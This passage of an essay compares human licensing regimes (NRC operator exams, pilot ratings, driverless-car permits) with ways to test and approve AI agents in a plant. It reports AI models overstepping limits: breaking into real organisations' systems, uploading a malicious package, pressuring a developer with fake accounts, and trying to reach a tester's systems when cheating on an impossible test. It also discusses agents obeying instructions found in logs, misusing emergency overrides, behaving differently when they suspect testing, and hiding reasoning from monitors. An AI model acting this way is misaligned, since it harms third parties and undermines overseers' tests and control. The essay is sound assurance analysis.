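The vice-president's email about the dismissal looks much the same, but in that case the agent should refuse. The two cases differ only in the sender's authority. *FraudBench* (2026) adds callers who lie about their authority to obtain something harmful, so an agent may have to refuse or pass the case to someone else.

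People routinely distinguish orders from other text. An operator who finds "use loop B" in a maintenance log will ask who wrote it and when, and will not treat it as an order. A language model agent receives its orders, the procedure and the log all as text, and may act on a sentence in the log as if its user had written it. Anyone who can write to something the agent reads could then influence what it does, deliberately or by accident.

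A developer can train a model to give found text less weight than its user's instructions. But a plant's procedures are usually found text too, and the gap between the two rows of Lee and colleagues' table suggests that many models already give them less weight than a user's request. Training a model to give all documents less weight could make this worse, while training it to follow them would make an instruction inserted by an attacker more dangerous. A plant can avoid some of the conflict if it supplies its procedures through a separate channel that only authorised staff can change, and tells the agent to treat everything else as information.

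For the most important rules, Panavas and colleagues recommend software outside the model that blocks forbidden commands, which is close to what Fitts and his colleagues proposed for controllers in 1951. Such a block is less effective if its exceptions are easy to use. Many of the tools in Lee and colleagues' scenarios had an emergency override, and agents most often broke a rule by using it after the normal route had failed. They were asked to enter a reason, but any text was accepted. The NRC's rule on emergency departures would have required a second person's agreement.

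## Examinations, licences and continued checks

A licensed senior operator must approve any emergency departure from a US nuclear plant's licence conditions. The NRC licenses everyone who works a reactor's controls or directs the people who do, except trainees under close supervision. Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operators' Licenses* (1987), sets the requirements for these licences. Selected and trained candidates must also pass an examination, and operators must undergo further checks for as long as they hold the licence.

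### What a reactor operator has to pass

A candidate cannot apply alone, because the plant that will employ them requests the examination, certifies that they have finished its training, and shows that it needs another operator. The plant also certifies the result of a medical examination. If a candidate falls short of the medical standard, the NRC can still grant a licence with conditions, such as wearing glasses on duty.

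The examination has three parts, and a candidate must pass them all. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* gives the details.

| Part | What the candidate does | How examiners judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper | Answers questions for up to six hours, on subjects from reactor physics to emergency procedures | The pass mark is 80%, with no rounding up |
| Walk-through | Carries out or simulates 15 tasks, most of them in the control room or simulator and the rest out in the plant | Each task has a standard, and some have a strict time limit |
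| Simulator test | Works in a crew through two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each | Examiners record each person's errors and assess teamwork and communication |

Several rules prevent a candidate from relying on a colleague's competence to pass. If a candidate asks for a colleague's check during the walk-through, the examiner only acknowledges the proposed action, whether it is right or wrong. Crew members may check one another in the simulator, but an error that a colleague corrects still counts against the person who began it. A candidate who notices a colleague's mistake and lets it pass may share the blame.

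Testers could apply the same principle to an AI agent. If a safety device stopped the agent from starting the pump on the leaking loop, the agent would fail the test even though the plant stayed safe.

The NRC also wants examiners to define failure exactly. Its example of a bad standard requires the operator to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. Tests of agents need similar care. For example, an agent could often pass the airline benchmark by doing nothing.

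A plant may write its own examination, subject to the NRC's approval, so strict rules apply to staff who have seen the questions. They may not teach the candidates or give them even general hints, such as saying that one version of the paper will not overlap with another. A candidate who fails must wait two months before reapplying. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

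### Keeping a licence

A licence covers one facility and only the controls it specifies. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the job. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties.

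Operators also requalify continuously, in programmes that last no more than two years. They take a written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. In the standard programme, they rehearse a coolant leak every year and rarer problems, such as a failed nuclear instrument, every two years. They must also keep up with changes to the plant's design and procedures, and see a doctor every two years.

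The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, a deliberate violation, a positive drug test, or any conduct it considers a hazard. Deliberate violations can also be crimes.

Pilots have a similar system. In the US, a pilot needs both a general certificate and a type rating for the particular model to command a jet or a large aircraft. An airline captain takes a proficiency check every year, and either another check or a simulator course about six months later. Airline pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

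A type rating covers every aircraft of the type because the manufacturer builds them all to much the same design. Reactors differ more, which is presumably why the NRC ties each licence to a facility. Approval for an AI agent would have to be at least as specific as an operator's, because identical copies of a model at two plants would work with different pumps, alarm names and instructions.

### How little an examination proves by itself

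Suppose a candidate gets through 50 test items without a mistake. If the candidate's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 50 times. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time. For n items:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The approximation is good for more than about 20 items, and the table gives exact values for smaller numbers.

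| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3, as in a long simulator test | 63% |
| 15, as in the walk-through | 18% |
| 50 | about 6% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Even these figures overstate what the examination shows. They depend on every item being a fair sample of the work, but answering a question about a pump is different from starting one. They also depend on a perfect score, whereas a candidate can pass the written paper with one answer in five wrong.

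Nobody concludes from this that licensed operators might fail at 6% of their tasks, because examiners already know a lot about people who have finished the same training. Suppose that 95% of trainees would fail to start the backup cooling once in 100 attempts, and that the other 5% never understood the lesson and would fail half the time. Before the examination, the average failure rate is about 3.5%. An examination with three simulated leaks would screen out seven in eight of the second group and hardly any of the first. Among those who pass all three, fewer than 1% are from the second group, and the average failure rate is 1.3%.

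Three trials alone could not rule out a failure rate of 63%. Nearly all the confidence in the lower figure comes from the plant's existing knowledge of its trainees, and the examiners only have to find the exceptions.

There is no comparable population for an agent, and earlier versions of the model are only a partial substitute. A far longer examination can make up for this, and 3,000 successful runs would support a much stronger claim than any human operator's test.

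The number of runs can be misleading, though. If testers run 30 different leaks 100 times each, they have 3,000 runs but only 30 leaks. An agent that passes every run could still consistently fail on up to about 10% of leaks. A single failure also raises the number of runs needed to support the same bound of 0.1%, from 3,000 to about 4,700.

The calculation also requires the tests to resemble the agent's real work in every respect that affects the agent's behaviour, and this is the hardest condition to meet.

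### Knowing the rules

The written test is the easiest part of an operator's examination to give a model, and probably the least informative. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models sample exams for four professional certificates in privacy and AI governance. The exam on US privacy law had 90 multiple-choice questions. Without reference material, GPT-5 answered 93.4% correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91.1%. The professional body does not publish its exact scoring method, but people generally need between 66% and 83% to pass. Only the smallest model, with 63.3%, scored clearly below that range.

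Those models are now well behind the leaders, so current ones would probably do even better. Yet the best agents passed only about half of the runs in Surge AI's handbook test. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that a model's knowledge of rules is weak evidence that it will apply them.

Knowing the law and applying it are more closely connected in people. Someone who has studied privacy law for months has usually also learned to read a file carefully and notice that a consent form is missing. Witherspoon and colleagues think the models did well because their training data includes legal texts, which are easy to obtain. A model can therefore know the law without having practised applying it. The sample papers were also on sale before the researchers ran their tests, so some models may have seen the questions.

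Lovén (2026) argues more broadly, in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, that institutions have long relied on competent-looking work usually coming from competent people, and that AI weakens this connection by making such work easy to produce. The essay is an opinion piece with no original data, but the examination results fit it well. A plant should use a written exam to find gaps in an agent's knowledge quickly, and base approval on what the agent does in a simulator.

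### Cheating

Part 55 forbids any activity that compromises an examination, whatever the person intended. The ban includes attempts that someone catches before they have any effect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has had to look for cheating by the models themselves. In one case, a set-up mistake made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

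The model gained nothing by trying to cheat, so a score sheet would show only an unsolved task. The NRC's broader definition is more useful here because even a failed attempt is evidence of how the agent behaves when it cannot finish a task.

Successful cheating is worse for the statistics. Suppose an agent finds a file containing the correct answer in 30 of 3,000 runs and uses it each time. The testers would record 30 successes that are not evidence of how well it diagnoses, and could no longer claim a failure rate below 0.1%. AISI uses software to search for cheating but treats its counts as minimums, because the software may miss some cases. A plant would also need to make cheating difficult, for instance by keeping the answers on a computer the agent cannot reach.

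### Agents that recognise a test

Every candidate for an operator's licence knows when they are being examined. This does not invalidate the result, because the examination mainly tests what they can do, and people cannot fake the ability to diagnose a leak. The plant's managers have other reasons to expect operators to use that ability at work.

Long runs of tests on an agent would have to show both that it can do the job properly and that it will. If the agent behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, the tests can still show that it is able to do the job properly, but not that it will do so the rest of the time.

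Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes trials of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. If the same were true of 3,000 simulated leaks, only 120 runs would show how the agent acts without that suspicion. Even if the agent failed in none of them, 120 runs could not support an upper bound on its failure rate lower than 2.5%.

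That calculation may be too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. But AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

After Claude Mythos 5 behaved badly in a cybersecurity test, newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Only better training would give prospective users a reason to expect good behaviour outside the laboratory.

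Testers can look for suspicion in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The NRC similarly encourages operators in the simulator to say aloud what they notice and why they are acting. Reading a model's reasoning is becoming less dependable. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts.

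The agent might therefore have had suspicions that it never wrote down in some of the 120 runs where it seemed unsuspecting. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on this work, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

Even if an agent often suspects it is being tested, its test results could still represent its real behaviour, provided it suspects a test just as often during real work, and for the same reasons. A plant could move towards this by replaying recordings from its own instruments in tests, and by continuing to run drills after the agent enters service. An agent that can never tell a drill from a real leak cannot treat them differently, but it might treat both as drills.

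### Agents that mistake the real world for a test

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models made that mistake and broke into real organisations' systems during tests. An outside company had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. The models encountered evidence that their surroundings were real, but gave it too little weight and carried on with the task. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

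The models' false instructions partly excuse them, but a careful human tester with the same instructions would probably still have stopped on finding a real company's data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites poor operational security as a cause, along with two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The incidents also show how strongly a measured failure rate depends on the conditions. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet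 access. In nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations. For example, XenoSpectrum reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

The two rates are not directly comparable, since the tasks differed and the larger set included other models. But someone who had seen only the first rate could have badly misjudged the second situation. A very large number of runs gives a precise rate only for the mix of cases in those runs, which may differ from the cases a plant will face.

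Finding the failures is also difficult. Anthropic's first search missed a group of runs that had also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million records. Software selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents as serious. No employer could examine a person's past so thoroughly. However, a Claude model reviewing another's records may overlook the same things, so finding no others is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many records.

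After thousands of simulated leaks, an agent in a control room might mistake a real one for another exercise and try something risky to see what happens. The NRC tells candidates to operate the simulator as if it were the real plant. People almost never mistake the real plant for the simulator, because they know which building they are in, but an agent has to work this out from the data it receives. Its developer should therefore train it to act as though every leak is real, and testers should avoid telling it that its actions have no consequences.

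Testers then have to make sure that the actions have no consequences outside the test. AISI had provided internet access so that models would have the tools a real attacker has. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, starting to monitor runs in real time and reconsidering the tests' design. These changes make harm less likely, but restricting access could make the tests less realistic.

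This conflict should be milder for a plant. An agent that controls cooling doesn't need access to the open internet, and a simulator with no connection to the real pumps can reproduce every reading and command the agent will use.

### What happens when an agent loses its approval

An examination tests an operator on only a few days, but the licence also affects what the operator does afterwards. It belongs to a named person who cannot transfer it, and losing it may mean losing a livelihood, so the operator has a reason to take care when nobody is watching. Revoking the licence also removes operators who have shown that they are unsafe.

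Withdrawing an agent's approval would remove an unsafe operator more effectively than revoking a person's licence. The plant could stop every copy at once, and other plants using the same model could stop theirs. But there is no good reason to expect the threat of withdrawal to make an agent more careful, because it has no career or income to protect.

Developers would be unwise to train an agent to avoid losing its approval, since the agent would then have a reason to hide its mistakes. An agent that doesn't mind being replaced is easier to deal with. People are also tempted to hide their mistakes, which is one reason the NRC can revoke a licence for a false statement.

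A plant that stops every copy of its agent loses all of that agent's work at once, whereas the rest of a shift can carry on when the NRC suspends one operator. The plant would need people ready to take over.

The rule on minimum shifts may not guarantee that human operators are ready. For a shift to count, an operator must hold a licensed position, carry out its duties and take responsibility for them. A person who supervises an agent for seven shifts a quarter might satisfy the wording without having controlled anything. The plant would have to schedule shifts on which people do the work themselves, or the human licences would gradually become weaker evidence that their holders can run the plant.

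### Who would answer for an agent

Lovén points out that professional licences cannot specify what a signature means when a machine did most of the work behind it. One of the essay's proposals is a credential whose holder accepts strict liability for any AI output they sign, which means they must pay for harm it causes even if they were not careless.

This would make people cautious about signing, and they would probably ask for better evidence first. It would work badly if the plant made the operator on shift sign, because that operator would have too little time to evaluate the agent. Everyone might blame the signer and leave the agent unchanged.

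A better candidate is a named engineer who approves one version of the agent for one plant. The engineer would have weeks to examine the test results and could limit the agent's controls or refuse approval. The engineer would need the authority to withdraw the agent later, even when this is expensive for the plant, to be truly responsible for it. Penalties for a false statement or a deliberate violation could then apply to the engineer much as they apply to an operator.

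The developer knows more than the engineer about how the model was made and sees how it behaves elsewhere. Part 55 deals with a similar gap in knowledge between the NRC and the plant. If an operator develops a permanent condition that makes them medically unfit, the plant must notify the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis. An agent's developer could have a comparable duty to report newly discovered faults, preferably with a much shorter deadline, since one fault may affect every copy. If the developer hid a fault, it would then be liable for the result, rather than the engineer who relied on its report.

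The operator on shift would remain responsible for their own actions, such as ignoring a clear warning from the agent or switching off an alarm. Dividing responsibility this way takes more work than making one person responsible for everything, but each person would answer for something they can control.

### Which changes should end an approval

An operator's licence becomes inactive without practice, but an AI agent does not lose its skills through disuse. Elapsed time is therefore a poor guide to when an agent's approval should end, and the plant should look at what has changed since the agent was tested.

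An approval should cover the whole arrangement the testers examined, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the plant's equipment.

| Change | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| New, retrained or compressed weights | The approval ends, and the new version takes every test |
| New standing instructions | The approval ends, because even a sentence urging the agent to finish can make it break more rules |
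| A new way of storing or shortening the record of earlier steps | The approval ends, because the record can affect later decisions |
| Control of another pump or valve | The agent may not use it until it has passed tests with all its controls together |
| A renamed alarm or rearranged data table | Testers repeat every scenario that includes it, and a random sample of the others |
| A new pump or revised procedure | Engineers update the simulator, then testers repeat the affected scenarios and a random sample of the others |

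Repeating the tests is much cheaper for an agent than for people, so the sensible course in doubtful cases is to repeat them all.

The 737 MAX shows the risk of deciding too quickly that a change is small. The FAA allowed pilots who already had a 737 type rating to fly the new model after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS. After the two crashes, the FAA required simulator training. Those who classify a change need to know everything it affects, but often the manufacturer has that knowledge and also wants a quick approval.

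If the agent runs on the developer's computers, the plant cannot calculate a checksum for the model and has to take the developer's word that the model hasn't changed. For a credited action, running a fixed copy on site would be safer, and the agent would keep working if the plant lost its outside connection.

Part 55 also requires a plant to test its simulator's performance for as long as the simulator is in use, and to correct any differences it finds. Before an operating test, the plant must show the NRC any failures it has not yet corrected. If trainees use the simulator to gain their required experience at the controls, its model must also match the reactor's latest load of fuel. If an agent has done 3,000 runs on the same simulator, an uncorrected error could affect all of them.

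Frequent updates also make a lucky pass more likely, because each new version gets another chance at the test. An agent that fails on one leak in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If a developer submits 20 such versions in turn, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The NRC's waiting periods limit repeated attempts by people, since a candidate who keeps failing soon has to wait two years to try again. The plant could count every version of an agent submitted and make the test longer. To keep the chance of a lucky pass at about 5% across all 20 versions, each would need to complete about 6,000 runs without a failure.

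## Proposals and trials of licences for machines

For more than a decade, engineers, lawyers and regulators have proposed licences for driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, medical software and AI agents. A few have tried similar schemes. Many of the proposals start from the fact that people already rely on pilots and drivers whose brains nobody can inspect. If a test of behaviour is enough to license a pilot or driver, it might be enough to license a machine.

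### The check-ride argument and its critics

In 2020 Mark Roboff, who chaired the AI committee of the engineering society SAE International, argued in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that AI systems could be assessed much as pilots are. Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but they can't follow the inner workings of a neural network, and the committee had found no clear way to certify one under existing standards. Roboff pointed out that examiners have the same problem with pilots, since nobody could interpret a recording of a pilot's neurons firing. Aviation relies instead on training and a check ride, which is a test flight with an examiner. For an AI system, the equivalent of a good ground school would be training data that represents the real world, and the equivalent of the check ride would be demanding tests in a simulator.

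This shows that a regulator can approve a component without understanding how it works inside. It doesn't show that passing the same kind of test would be enough to make a machine safe, because a human examiner relies on much that the test doesn't measure. A ten-year-old who drives well still can't get a driving licence, because the age limit is a rough substitute for maturity. Maturity includes noticing that something is wrong, stopping before it gets worse and allowing for other people's mistakes, and a half-hour road test can't check all of that. The age limit works fairly well because people mature at similar rates, but the age of a piece of software doesn't indicate how cautious it is.

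The philosophers London and Danks raise a related objection in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). They argue that a driving test samples a few human abilities and assumes that anyone who has them can cope with roads in general. They also point out that drivers work out what kind of situation they are in, though no one lists this as part of the job. A driver who sees ice switches off the cruise control, but a car with no driver has to recognise the ice itself before any standard for driving on ice can help. A regulator would need to know whether the list of possible situations is finite, which features identify each one, whether those features change from place to place, and how quickly the car recovers from a wrong guess. London and Danks doubt that anyone can write a conventional performance standard until such questions are answered.

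The FAA rejected the comparison with people. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, the agency adopted the principle of treating AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a human. It gave two main reasons. Talking about AI as if it were a person obscures the designer's responsibility, and it leads pilots to expect human mistakes from a system that fails in other ways. An AI system may therefore fly the aircraft as an autopilot does but can't be a copilot. The roadmap even avoids the phrase "trust in AI". The Air Current, a trade publication, described an emerging consensus in the industry that AI should be treated as a tool.

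Roboff and the FAA agree more about evidence than about language. Designers of conventional aircraft systems derive each detailed requirement from a more general one and explain the connection. The FAA accepts that they can't do this for a neural network, whose thousands of weights don't correspond to any requirement. It suggests, as one remedy, extensive stress testing of the AI component, followed by further tests of the whole system and the aircraft. This resembles a very long check ride, except that the FAA would still set the amount of scrutiny by how dangerous a failure would be, and would allow AI into minor functions first.

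The FAA is also stricter with machines than with people about learning in service. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Each new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance. Nobody can approve every version of a learning system, so the FAA treats how to assure one as a subject for research. A pilot's licence, by contrast, covers someone who learns on every flight, and regulators count that experience in the pilot's favour.

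Neither side has a finished standard yet. Roboff expected the joint committee of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE to produce one by autumn 2022. In slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft due at the end of December 2026, with a supplement on reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027. Although the committee's chairman proposed the check ride, the document is an engineering standard that covers how companies develop and assure machine-learning systems.

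The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. The rules prepare for AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the rules to particular parts of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Only a draft concept paper covers machines that operate while the human is far away or absent, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until August.

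The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses what should happen to a pilot's legal duties when no pilot is on board. It covers licences, medical fitness, emergencies, and criminal and civil liability. Its options for the rules of the air are to amend the existing rules, apply only those that make sense without a pilot, or write a new set.

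Emergencies are probably the hardest of these. In the US, only the pilot in command, not the airline, may break the rules to deal with an emergency in flight. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, Blanks, Cook and colleagues ask who should have this power when software is flying. They raise the possibility that the airline could write the permitted exceptions in advance and have the regulator approve them. But each exception then becomes another procedure, which covers only the emergencies that somebody foresaw. Blanks and colleagues think only people or their organisations can be accountable, even when the software makes the decision. Airlines already work this way with maintenance, since an airline that sends an engine to an outside workshop must still make sure the workshop does the job properly.

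### Military aircraft

One of the most detailed designs for a machine's licence comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a military authority should license a system for particular missions in particular conditions, much as a driver needs a separate licence for a bus. It describes a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push the drone off course and spoil its speed estimates, which makes it likely to hit things. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. The next could add either strong winds or tall obstacles, but not both, and general permission would come last. An agent in the invented plant could likewise be licensed first for leaks in which every sensor works.

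A set of dependability cases would support each licence. These are safety cases extended to cover matters such as security and effectiveness. Besides test results, Tate and colleagues want evidence from formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has some property, and from records of how the system was developed and how it has performed in similar conditions.

To score behaviour, they propose "normative oracles", models of what good behaviour looks like. An oracle is easier to build than the system it judges. For example, it is easier to tell that a vehicle has got stuck than to choose a good path over rough ground. Some oracles could keep checking the system in service, and the military could recall it if its decisions moved further from the standard. A system that learns in service would need retesting at intervals or after particular events. If it had got worse, its owners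 might be able to reset it to the version they first approved, which is impossible with a human pilot.

The monitoring itself also needs to be monitored. On the Boeing 787, developers added a routine to detect and handle misaligned packets of transponder data. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored its performance in tests, so the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

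Tate and colleagues did not license any system, and concluded that existing methods were not good enough to put learning systems into service. Their scheme takes the word "licence" and the idea of limited permission from the licensing of human drivers, but still requires nearly all the engineering evidence.

The nearest thing to a trial came a few years later, in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020). It starts from the US Navy's two kinds of approval. Engineers certify that an aircraft is safe when flown by a qualified pilot. A commanding officer qualifies the pilot, who needs a minimum of flying hours and demonstrated skills, and whose judgement the officer must trust when something unplanned happens. An aircraft that flies itself needs both approvals, but the Navy had no process for qualifying an aircraft as a pilot.

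Costello used records from a UH-1 helicopter that Aurora Flight Sciences had equipped to choose a landing place and land by itself. A test pilot sat on board, ready to take over. Nobody had applied for a clearance, so Costello assessed the records as if someone had.

Six flights followed a script. The software had to find a spot that was large, level and clear enough, while the test team put equipment cases in the way or drove a golf cart into the landing area during the approach. The helicopter landed 33 times without breaking any requirement, and Costello passed it. With 95% confidence, 33 landings without a failure show only that it would fail at fewer than about 9% of such landings.

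The helicopter made 15 more flights and 46 more landings during a Marine Corps exercise in the Californian desert, including one landing in a dust cloud that would have blinded a human pilot. But the software treated shrubs and tumbleweed as obstacles. A pilot would know that the wind from the rotor blows tumbleweed away. When Marines laid out sandbags to mark where they wanted the helicopter to land, the software avoided the sandbags and picked another spot, so the pilot landed by hand.

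Costello shared these results with senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders, and all of them concluded that the system was not fit to make a pilot's decisions. Costello reports that none of its landing decisions in the desert would have been unsafe, so the officers were rejecting poor judgement more than danger. They judged the system only from the records, whereas a commanding officer usually knows the pilot.

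The scripted flights gave them a better reason. On two of those six flights, the pilot had to take over because the helicopter was heading for trees. The software needed several seconds to turn its laser readings into a new route, and Aurora solved the problem by making the helicopter wait longer before departing. Costello's test covered only landings, so neither event counted as a failure and both flights have perfect scores. A human pilot who nearly hit a tree on the way to the tested manoeuvre would surely not have passed.

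Costello proposes approving a machine on the basis of what it will not do. Naval pilots check a landing site's size, slope, wind, elevation and escape route, and whether the engine has power to spare. These checks can define limits, and software that reached one of them would fall back on behaviour that engineers already understand. Costello wrote the landing rules in formal logic, analysed them with a theorem prover, and worked through all 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no conditions. This can guarantee that a helicopter with accurate readings will not land at a bad site, but it doesn't help the helicopter recognise tumbleweed. A current AI model might well do that better than the software of 2018, but its developers could not work through all its possible decisions in the same way.

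Later work has continued to take an engineering approach. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* describes a naval summit that agreed on a strategy for certifying single functions, using in-flight refuelling as the example. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that nobody knows how black-box AI will perform in untested scenarios, and recommends repeated rounds of testing and continued validation of the system.

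### Driverless cars

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan proposed a driving test for self-driving cars in 2015. Tests for human drivers mostly cover eyesight, knowledge of the rules and physical control of the vehicle. One of their arguments was that self-driving cars will vary in ability, as people do, because sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers (Degroat, 2015, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*).

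The comparison does not hold for learner's permits. A teenager who practises in good weather also becomes somewhat better at driving in bad weather. Fortune (2015) reported the argument that a driverless car would not improve in this way and would need a software update from its manufacturer, though machine learning might change this. Manufacturers can now train better software on driving data, but the result is a new version that needs its own test.

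Researchers at the University of Michigan have since built such a test. *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, an article in The Hill by the directors of Mcity, the university's test centre for driverless vehicles, describes an examination in two parts. The first part has about 50 tests of ordinary competence. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) gives examples such as turning left across traffic without a green arrow and giving way to a small pedestrian. The second part tests the software in a wide range of the most dangerous situations. Mcity's facilities include a mock town.

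The table compares Mcity's test with two legal regimes and a scheme that London and Danks propose, modelled on the approval of new drugs.

| Scheme | Who judges the vehicle, and on what | What approval allows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity's test | Mcity or another tester, on driving in set scenarios | The manufacturer can certify its own vehicle, but gains no legal permission | There is no permission to withdraw |
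| California's permits | The state, largely on evidence from the manufacturer | Testing with a safety driver, testing without one, or public use, each under its own permit | The state suspends or revokes the permit |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, on whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The vehicle drives itself, and a named company answers for how it drives | The government suspends or withdraws its authorisation |
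| London and Danks | A regulator, on simulations and controlled trials, then on closely monitored driving | Use in the conditions that the trials covered | Any change to hardware, software or conditions of use calls for a new evaluation |

In London and Danks's scheme, a delivery van that moves from a few fixed routes to any address in the city needs a new evaluation even if its software stays the same. They also think a claim such as "two million miles without an accident" means little unless the company says where and in what conditions the vehicle drove those miles.

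Mcity has put several commercial systems through the first part of its test and found faults that their developers had to correct. Its directors don't report whether cars that pass have fewer crashes. The test could also become less informative with repeated use, because a developer that adjusts its software until the car passes has in effect trained on the test scenarios, which the NRC forbids in its crew trials. Henry Liu, Mcity's head, accepts that no test could prevent every crash and compares its purpose to keeping incompetent people off the road.

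Driving on public roads provides another kind of evidence. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but insurance claims are harder to bias in its favour than a test on a track. Deaths are too rare for a study of that size to show whether the robotaxis reduce them. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and nearly 40,000 people die, which is roughly one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death, nearly ten times as many as the study covered. This is why testers fill a test with rare dangers, but to estimate a crash rate they must also know how often each danger occurs on real roads.

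A comparison with people also needs to specify which people. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* raises this problem for pilots, whose abilities vary widely. Britain's Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a harder standard than matching the average driver. According to Mcity's directors, as many as half of fatal crashes involve drink or speeding, so a car could beat the average just by avoiding those two causes. The phrase comes from the law on human driving, where courts apply it to one person's conduct on one occasion, so somebody still has to turn it into a measurable rate for a whole fleet. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot schemes for commercial services from spring 2026.

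California has the longest record of issuing permits and withdrawing them. Before a new rule took effect in September 2014, almost anyone with a driving licence could try out a self-driving car on the state's roads (Kopytoff, 2014, *Will we need a learner's permit for self-driving cars?*). *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes the best-known test of the system, which came nine years later. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. Its software did not detect that she was trapped underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her 20 feet.

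Pulling over after a collision is normally correct, and an examiner would give a learner credit for it. Hardly any driving test would check what a driver does when a person is under the car. Human drivers don't need that test, because anybody who had just seen a pedestrian disappear under the bonnet would stop and look. London and Danks have this kind of fact about people in mind.

Cruise then submitted a crash report that left out the dragging. California suspended its permit, the chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually closed the company. The permit had not prevented the accident, but it let the state take every driverless Cruise car off the road at once, which made sense because they all ran the same software. The NRC can penalise operators for their own false statements, but here the company had made the report, so the state had to judge whether the company was honest.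 A licence for a machine therefore depends partly on whether the organisation behind it can be trusted, and a driving test does not assess that.

*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, March 2026) suggests another reason for copying human licences, which is that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. They may be right about the public. Mcity's directors cite a survey in which only 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving car, and most people can understand a left turn across traffic better than a dependability case. But an exam can win trust without predicting safety, and that trust would be misplaced if it persuaded people to accept a car with a fault like Cruise's. To avoid this, a regulator could publish the exam results but still base its decision on the engineering evidence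 and the driving record.

### Medicine and general-purpose agents

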